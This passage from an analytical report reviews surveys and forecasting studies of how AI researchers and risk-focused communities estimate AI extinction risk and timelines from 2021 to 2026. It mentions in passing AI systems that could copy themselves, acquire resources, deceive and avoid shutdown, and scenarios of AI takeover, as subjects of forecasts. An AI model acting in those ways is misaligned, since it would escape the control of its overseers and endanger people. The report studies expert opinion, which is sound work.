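| Carlsmith, catastrophe by 2070: over 10% | Failure to control AI: 10% | 0 or slightly more | 1 or slightly more | 10% |

Carlsmith's estimate and the 10% median that Clarke and colleagues found in 2021 were both about the same as the median researcher's estimate. The gap before ChatGPT was therefore between zero and 20 percentage points, depending on which estimate is used to represent the risk-focused communities. Bensinger's questions also cover more than extinction and permanent disempowerment, which makes the larger gaps look wider than they were.

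Bensinger did not repeat his survey, so the size of the gap in late 2023 is unknown. The gap stayed at 15 and 20 points if the risk-focused communities kept their 2021 views. If people close to the subject reacted to GPT-4 as Hinton and Bengio did, it more likely widened than narrowed.

ESPAI's question about "extremely bad" outcomes had a similar result. The share of researchers who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, which took them further from the people most worried about AI. In the AI Digest survey, three-quarters of respondents put the chance above 10%. These percentages probably understate the difference between the two groups, because ESPAI's 38% includes people who answered exactly 10%, a popular round number, while the AI Digest figure excludes such answers.

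Some public estimates from 2026 sound more alarming than any from 2021, but they cover much shorter periods. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes two. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage within a year. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

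Bensinger's questions had no deadline, so a person could consistently hold both Hubinger's 2026 view and the median view from 2021. Shlegeris's figure is harder to reconcile with an overall risk of 20% or 30%, because it would leave little of that risk for all the years after the first. However, the figure also counts wars and other harm short of extinction.

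## 2022 to 2026: studies that gave people of both views the same arguments

In 2022 and again in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had people with differing risk estimates explain their reasons to each other. Most of the disagreement remained both times, although the two sides should have moved closer if the gap came from missing information.

### A tournament with rewards for persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. It had 169 participants, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. Eighty were superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in past tournaments, and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers. Participants made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally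 after reading what another team had written. The organizers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts, which gave participants a reason to share good arguments.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither group persuaded the other much. Yet they often agreed about the near future. The experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, a small difference compared with the eightfold one on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two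 groups were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions.

The tournament's experts included both well-published AI researchers from leading labs and people who studied existential risk at think tanks, so it did not directly test the gap between machine learning researchers in general and the risk-focused communities. The experts' median of 3% was close to the 5% that ESPAI respondents gave that summer. The people who disagreed with the experts were mostly skilled generalists.

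Several readers and participants thought the tournament had not given the arguments a fair chance. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never really encountered the case for AI extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions was too little to absorb it. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He had also forgotten that smart people still thought recent AI progress was mostly hype, and was unprepared to argue with them. Another participant, Damien Laird, saw comments and messages decline over the months.

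### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues designed a smaller and much more intensive study partly to test these complaints. It ran in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The eleven "skeptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, came from the tournament, where they had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the team expected each to put the risk above 10%. The team found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

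The skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side and had to summarize that person's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

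Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| | Skeptics, before | Skeptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The two groups' median estimates were 24.9 percentage points apart at the start and 19.9 at the end. Converted to odds, the concerned group's median fell from about 330 times the skeptics' median to about 210 times. Even after two months, the highest estimate among the skeptics (2%) was below the lowest in the concerned group (2.4%).

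Little of this narrowing came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4. One of these three, who went from 60% to 30%, mentioned the public statement by leading figures in AI. Only one of the six cited something that sounds like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. A fifth had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the skeptics, who had received most of the new reading, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typo.

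The two groups seemed to understand each other. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group's account of its opponents' case closely matched what the opponents had written. Concerned participants knew that skeptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone and distrusted long chains of theory. Skeptics knew that concerned participants saw alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) as an unsolved technical problem and expected competition to make companies careless. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the skeptics simply hadn't heard the arguments. But people can list an argument without appreciating its force, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer.

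The most serious objection is that the team chose the skeptics for their skepticism. They had already spent a summer in a tournament where people tried to persuade them that AI was dangerous, and they still put the risk below 1%. Anyone these arguments could easily persuade was probably no longer in the pool when the study began. A typical machine learning researcher, who starts at 5% and may never have discussed the subject at length, could well react differently. Choosing committed skeptics makes sense for studying why disagreement persists, but it makes the result a poor estimate of how persuasive the arguments are in general.

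The study also gave participants arguments but very little new evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the groups started with different priors and learned little from discussion about what AI would actually do. A skeptic who wants to see dangerous behavior before worrying is not being stubborn by staying at 0.1% after 80 hours of discussion. The information explanation could therefore still hold if the missing information is about events and nobody had it yet.

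The study also had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the concerned participants would have lowered their estimates just as much without it, for example from reading the news.

Such small changes in belief may be common when scholars collaborate with opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants in such projects whether they or their adversary had changed their beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and about 41% said it was complicated.

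### What would change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their view of the risk. The participants and the team suggested about 250, nearly all of which could be settled by 2030. The team turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and studied four at greater length. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would consider the risk if it happened.

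A good crux can close a very large gap. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both would say 90% if a certain event happened by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the event will happen, so their disagreement will disappear in 2030. The team found no crux like this.

The best question they found was whether the evaluator METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild. There were 121 ways to pair a skeptic with a concerned participant. For 49 of those pairs, one of two versions of this question was expected to reduce disagreement the most. The study gave participants aliases, and the middle pair on this question was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, who was concerned:

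| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the team combined into 22.2%. The gap they should expect in 2030 is therefore

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

or about one point less than now. The team's own measure, which uses a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at just over 5%. Most of the expected agreement comes from the case where evaluators find nothing and the concerned side relaxes a little. If they do find these abilities, Blake and Yael will be further apart than before.

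Part of the reason for such a small figure is mathematical. A person's current estimate *p* has to equal the average of what they expect to believe later:

*p* = *c* × *p*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *p*₀

where *c* is the chance of the event, *p*₁ the estimate if it happens and *p*₀ the estimate if it doesn't. A skeptic at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to anything that would raise their estimate to 1%. The median skeptic did say that the METR finding would raise their estimate to 1%, ten times its starting level, but thought it only 1% likely. An event can be very persuasive to skeptics and still score badly as a crux, because they don't expect it.

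The 5% figure also doesn't measure how much all the evidence up to 2030 could change participants' beliefs, because the team never asked what they would believe if several of these events happened together. Several surprises might move people much further than any single one.

If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their risk estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change. Of the questions with a 2030 deadline, this was the most informative for the concerned group. The most informative for the skeptics was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would come to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more.

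Rosenberg and colleagues think a more likely explanation than tribal loyalty is that when people whose judgment you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something that would persuade you too. But each side trusted different people, and reading the same material had not changed that. This fits the selection explanation better than the information one.

Participants also disagreed about whether the same event would raise or lower the risk. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Both camps included people who thought it would raise the risk and people who thought it would lower it, while all four who saw no effect were skeptics. Some reasoned that very useful AI is a step toward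 very dangerous AI, and others that AI must be under control in an economy growing that fast.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer on some long-run questions. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The skeptics' doubts were about what would follow. They gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, against 4% in the concerned group, and they expected robotics and many uncommon, awkward tasks to hold it back. The median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among the skeptics and 2045 in the concerned group.

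At one participant's suggestion, the team also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the human population, or a collapse in well-being.

| Median chance of a bad outcome from AI | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The columns do not add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. The two groups gave similar totals over the whole period, but the concerned group placed almost all of its probability in this century, while the skeptics spread theirs out.

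That is partly a disagreement about speed. But I would not rely heavily on the 30% and 40% figures, because nobody has shown any skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead, and a population much less happy than today's is a very different outcome from extinction.

 

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* objected that the focus on extinction could mislead, because someone may think extremely bad outcomes from AI are much more likely than extinction. The objection has some force, because the study counted only extinction or a near-total collapse lasting a million years, while ESPAI's extinction questions also include permanent disempowerment. The participant who shifted probability from extinction to a takeover counted as less worried in this study, but might have given ESPAI the same answer as before. Still, the two groups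 also disagreed when the threshold was milder. The median skeptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 32%.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to habits of reasoning that have little to do with AI. Skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, and they listed the many things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and they listed what would have to go right for humanity to survive. These two approaches can lead to very different estimates. If extinction requires four steps, each with an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, but if survival requires four such steps, the probability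 of extinction is about 94%.

The institute also noticed that the skeptics met deadlines more often and spent longer on each question, and wondered whether they were more conscientious. This is only weak evidence of a difference in temperament, because each side had just eleven people and most of the skeptics came from a pool of prize-winning forecasters.

### Knowing the arguments and being worried

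Outside these small studies, survey evidence seems to favor the information explanation. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked whether they knew various AI safety concepts. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Still, 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

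Knowing the concepts may make people more concerned, or concerned people may be more likely to seek them out. The same ambiguity applies to the ESPAI respondents who had thought most about the subject. The term "instrumental convergence" also comes from the risk-focused communities, so knowing it partly measures how much contact someone has had with them. A researcher could have worked out the same idea without ever meeting the name. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and one of 111 volunteers may not represent the field.

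Separating the explanations requires teaching instrumental convergence to people who don't know the concept and seeing whether they become more worried. The adversarial collaboration came close to doing this. Its skeptics discussed the concept at length, and one of them, Eve, listed among the other side's best arguments that it was "possible, perhaps likely, under certain preconditions." The skeptics' median risk estimate still ended at 0.12%. Knowing the concept was not enough to make these skeptics much more worried, but they were not typical of the experts who had never heard of it.

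### An evening at Harvard

A March 2026 study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did reach some newcomers. At the event, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk of about 13 minutes based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then had a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and afterward the audience asked questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

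About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 chose a higher range and six chose a lower one.

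The change depended strongly on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is the best evidence in any of these studies that arguments can change minds. People who knew little changed their views most, as we would expect if they were learning something, and people who already knew the arguments mostly didn't change theirs. The expert row adds almost no evidence because it depends on two people who moved down.

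However, the audience's views before the talk are evidence against the information explanation. Familiarity with AI risk had no significant relationship with estimated risk, so people who had heard only a little were about as worried as those who had heard a great deal. Their worry can't have come mainly from long study of the arguments. But choosing to attend may have hidden a link between knowledge and concern. People who know little about AI risk and aren't worried about it have little reason to attend a talk on it, so the newcomers who came were probably more worried than newcomers in general.

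Kestin and Soares's method of measuring the change is also open to challenge. They were the moderator and the speaker, and they asked the audience for its opinion right after a talk whose title announced the answer. Some people may have raised their estimates out of politeness or because of a passing mood. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure, as Kestin and Soares point out, but doesn't remove it. The audience also had only an hour to weigh the case for extinction risk, most of it made by one speaker. Without a second survey some weeks later, there is no way to know how much of the newcomers' 12-point rise lasted.

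## 2024 to 2026: whether researchers kept moving

No published survey has shown whether machine learning researchers moved their timelines again after October 2023. The best evidence of later change comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a more mixed group whose members slightly raised their estimates of AI's impact between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

### The same people, nine months apart

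According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters every month. An "expert" on this panel may therefore be an economist who has never trained a model, whereas everyone in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) had published at a leading AI venue.

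In its first survey, in the summer of 2025, the institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. It repeated the question between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Panelists answered on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch). Panelists give a probability for each level, and their rating is the average weighted by those probabilities:

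rating = Σ (level × probability)

The institute could match 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. It also surveyed members of the public.

| Mean rating of AI's impact by 2040 | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to experts moving a fifth of their probability up one level. In 2026 the average expert gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, leaving 30% for level 7 and below.

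The question always refers to 2040, so the passage of time alone shouldn't raise the answers. Someone who expects to give a higher rating next year has reason to give it now. The increase therefore suggests that AI advanced faster over those nine months than the panel had expected.

Most panelists changed little, however. About 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% (roughly 40 people) rose by more than a point and 11% (roughly 29) fell by more than a point. If each person who moved that far had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about a quarter of the time. The change in the mean is better evidence because it uses everyone's answers. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level also grew, from 38% to 53%, and that level replaced "technology of the decade" as the superforecasters'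 most common choice.

The difference between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. On some questions about timing, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts. One of these used a measure from the evaluator METR, which rates AI systems by how long the software tasks they can complete would take a human expert. The median expert expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, superforecasters had predicted that an AI would win gold at the mathematical Olympiad five years later than the AI experts predicted. The superforecasters in the two studies were not all the same people, but skilled generalists no longer appear to expect slower progress than experts do.

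The panel is limited evidence about other researchers. Its members answer questions about AI every month, so they probably follow the subject more closely than most people in the field. The matched results also leave out anyone who dropped out of the panel.

A level 10 technology could be wonderful or terrible, so a higher impact rating doesn't mean more worry. In 2026, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public. The institute gives no earlier figures for that question.

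### What the 2050 date means

The panel's median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI) assumes that more than half of LEAP's members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute first asked panelists how probable this was, then asked when it would happen if it did.

AGI here means a commercially available system that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute describes AGI in a footnote as beating "top human performance", which is a stricter standard.

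The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100. The overall chance by year *t* is

*P*(by *t*) = *P*(before 2100) × *P*(by *t*, if before 2100)

which lowers every figure by a fifth:

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5%. This date is approximate because multiplying the medians from two questions doesn't necessarily give the median of the combined forecast. Still, 2057 is a better date than 2050 to compare with unconditional forecasts, and using it widens the gap between the panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's dates.

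The panel's median AGI date is also ten years later than the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that Grace and colleagues reported from the 2023 ESPAI, even though HLMI includes physical work. That doesn't mean researchers had moved back toward longer timelines, because the two surveys differ in who they asked and how they combined the answers. The panel includes many people from outside machine learning, and the institute reports the median panelist's answer, while ESPAI averages everyone's probability curves. Panelists may also have allowed for a delay between AGI arriving and most of their colleagues agreeing that it had. Despite the title of its announcement, the institute gives no earlier AGI forecast to compare with this one.

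### When a share of votes is not a probability

Another LEAP question caused a dispute that matters for anyone quoting the panel. In the first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would, at that point, choose each scenario as the best match. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress.

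*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist gives probability *p* to a fast-moving future in which a share *a* of the panel would vote "rapid", and expects a share *b* to do so otherwise. The share this person should expect is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

This is guaranteed to equal *p* only if everyone votes "rapid" in the first case and nobody does in the second.

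Two hypothetical panelists, Dana and Eli, could both answer 23% while expecting different outcomes. Dana sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will vote "rapid", and otherwise expects no votes for it. Eli is certain that the panel will be divided and that 23% will vote "rapid". Only Dana thinks a "rapid" majority is quite possible. If Dana gives the most likely share instead of the average, the answer is 0%.

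One of the report's authors defended the wording, arguing that the institute can count votes in 2030 and reward accurate predictions, but that there is no neutral way to establish which scenario best matched reality. But the institute accepted the criticism of how it had presented the results. By December 2, 2025, it had changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

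The critic also thought the options could push answers upward, because even the slow scenario had AI handling about half of all eight-hour freelance software jobs. The report's author replied that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. So people who expected the same rate of progress after 2025 could still answer differently if they disagreed about what AI could do in 2025.

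The AGI question doesn't have the vote-share problem because panelists give the probability that a majority will agree, which is a definite event. The correction therefore doesn't undermine the 2050 date.

### The missing ESPAI results

Another ESPAI would be the most useful evidence on whether the 2023 change continued. AI Impacts ran one in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but it does not appear to have published them since.

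A 2024 survey as large as the previous one could detect fairly small changes. The 95% interval around the 2022–2023 change in the HLMI wait was about five years either way, mostly because only 461 people had answered the question in 2022. With 1,714 answers in both years and a similar spread, the margin would be

4.9 × √(1/1714 + 1/1714) / √(1/461 + 1/1714) ≈ 3.2 years

Another 13-year shift or a return to the 2022 forecast would be easy to see in the answers. But the answers would reflect opinion in 2024, before most of the progress that led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecasts in 2026.

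### Researchers' views in 2024 and 2025

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues ran the largest survey of researchers since 2023, but they did not ask for dates or probabilities. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv since 2020 and collected answers between June 20 and July 22, 2024. They first reported the answers in *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) analyzes 4,260 responses.

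O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, which matches the number of responses that O'Donovan's team analyzed. Both figures are well below ESPAI's 15%, though O'Donovan's team offered no payment and sent only two reminders. They also surveyed a broader group, including scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

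Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. The team deliberately left AGI undefined, and according to Tech Brew (2025) the question had no timeline. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2130 could both call it inevitable, so the answers can't show whether forecasts had moved since 2023.

O'Donovan and colleagues sorted by hand 3,718 answers to an open question about the one thing that most worried respondents. Only 3.4% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse and 8.8% for misinformation. This is the result that seems to conflict most with ESPAI. The team sees it as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

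The 3.4% figure depends on how the categories were defined. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0% of answers), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together, the five categories make up at most 12% of answers, and probably somewhat less because one answer could count in up to three categories. On this broader count, worries about powerful AI were about as common as worries about malicious use.

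A person's biggest worry is weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is. A researcher can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. As a group, ESPAI respondents in 2023 answered in much the same way, ranking false information as their top concern. The two surveys are compatible, and O'Donovan and colleagues' figures don't show that concern had fallen.

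Respondents who expected AGI did not necessarily want to slow AI development. Those who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely than those who did not to want AI developed as quickly as possible, even though they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%).

Skepticism about current methods also remained common. According to The Decoder, Francesca Rossi, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), led a panel of 24 researchers between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The panel surveyed 475 people, and 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Natural language processing researchers had expressed similar doubts in 2022, but the questions and respondents were different, so the similarity doesn't establish that GPT-4 left researchers' views unchanged.

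O'Donovan and colleagues summarize two other surveys, both published in 2025. The Pew Research Center asked 1,013 AI experts about AI's effects on society and found them more optimistic than the American public, although both groups wanted more regulation. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. These results help explain how researchers could report a substantial risk of disaster and still be positive about the technology, but neither survey measured change since 2023.

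### Whether researchers increasingly want to slow down

Three surveys since 2023, placed side by side, could suggest growing support for slower progress. In October 2023, 35% of ESPAI respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, while 38% chose faster progress. Tech Brew reported that in O'Donovan and colleagues' 2024 survey, about four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

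The figures of 35%, 40% and more than 50% come from different questions, so they don't show a trend. ESPAI respondents compared possible rates of progress over five years. Disagreeing with "as quickly as possible" is a weaker position than wanting a slowdown, since it includes people who are happy with the current pace. "Frontier" development is narrower than AI as a whole, so a researcher could want to slow the largest models while speeding up work on medical imaging.

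The 2026 figure also can't yet count as a finding about machine learning researchers in general. Sandle's summary omits who ran the survey, who was invited, the response rate and the question wording. The respondents could be a representative sample of the field or a few hundred volunteers who were already worried. The timing might also matter, since researchers answered that autumn after prominent public warnings. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that in September Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term".

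In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They wanted society to have the option of buying time, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

### A high chance of a smaller catastrophe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report the most alarming recent numbers in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds were in a single study, so changes between them would show the effect of exchanging views rather than a trend over the years.

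The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. They gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organizations and governments continued their existing practices. The highest estimate was 21.5% (interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design and the ability to spread itself. Competition between AI developers or countries came next among the most severe risks, at 16.6%. With practical safeguards in place, five risks were still above 10% and all 24 were above 5%.

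These figures aren't directly comparable with ESPAI's 5% for extinction, which they far exceed despite covering only five years. A catastrophe in this study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. A single very destructive hurricane can cost $100 billion. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, which would make a million deaths about a hundred times as costly as the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to picture.

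The number of risks above 10% shows how broad the definition is. If the 18 risks were independent, the estimates would imply a chance of about 85% or more (1 − 0.9¹⁸) of at least one catastrophe by late 2030. The implied total is lower because the risks overlap heavily. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count under two or more of them. Even so, so many estimates above 10% would be very hard to make sense of if the experts had been thinking of anything close to extinction.

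The study also mixes machine learning researchers with people from the risk-focused communities, the two groups whose disagreement ESPAI helps to measure, so its averages can't show whether the researchers had moved toward those communities. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues thank by name include Alexander Meinke, who works on AI safety, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein.

### Which results measure change

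Only two of these sources report answers to the same forecasting questions at different times.

| Survey | Answers collected | People in the results | Comparison over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, in Grace and colleagues | 2016, 2022, 2023 | 2,778 in 2023 | Yes, with a new sample each time |
| LEAP, impact by 2040, from the Forecasting Research Institute | 2025, 2026 | 264 matched | Yes, the same people |
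| LEAP, AGI date | 2026 | Experts and superforecasters | None |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | 4,260 | None |
| AAAI panel | Published 2025 | 475 | None |
| Pew Research Center | Published 2025 | 1,013 | None |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | 272 | None |

The two series on timelines can't be combined into one trend, because the first ends in October 2023 and the second begins in mid-2025, with different respondents and a question about impact instead of dates. LEAP's results make it somewhat more likely that informed opinion was still moving toward faster or larger change in 2026, but they can't show whether machine learning researchers changed their estimate again after 2023 or stayed at 2047.

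Many individual forecasters moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier again at the start of 2026. LEAP's members might have done the same, but comparing only the summer 2025 and spring 2026 surveys could miss it. The second survey also came six months before the AI Futures Project's largest revision, so it doesn't measure how the panel reacted to the evidence behind that revision.

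No one has published a repeat of ESPAI's extinction-risk questions since 2023. Comparing results from different surveys doesn't fill the gap, because wording can change the answers enormously. The critic of LEAP's scenarios cites an earlier survey by the same institute in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events. These surveys therefore can't show whether researchers' estimates stayed flat after 2023 or rose substantially by late 2026.

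## How the forecasts of both groups compare with what happened

The forecasts that can now be checked give some evidence that the risk-focused communities predicted AI progress more accurately than most machine learning researchers, as they should have if they had better information. Researchers expected AI to take decades longer than it did to solve famous problems in mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the experts were more worried about AI than the superforecasters and underestimated its progress less. But nobody has asked representative samples of both groups the same questions and scored the answers. The tournament's more accurate forecasters were also no more worried about extinction than the less accurate ones.

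### Open problems in mathematics

In October 2023, respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) thought it would be 27 years before AI had an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but AI solved one in less than three. The task was to solve one problem from a list, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans." The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved only one of them by the summer of 2026.

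On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof shows that smooth motion in three dimensions can break down in finite time, settling a question open for roughly 90 years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that 10,000 AI agents found the answer and that the proof passed a formal check in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs.

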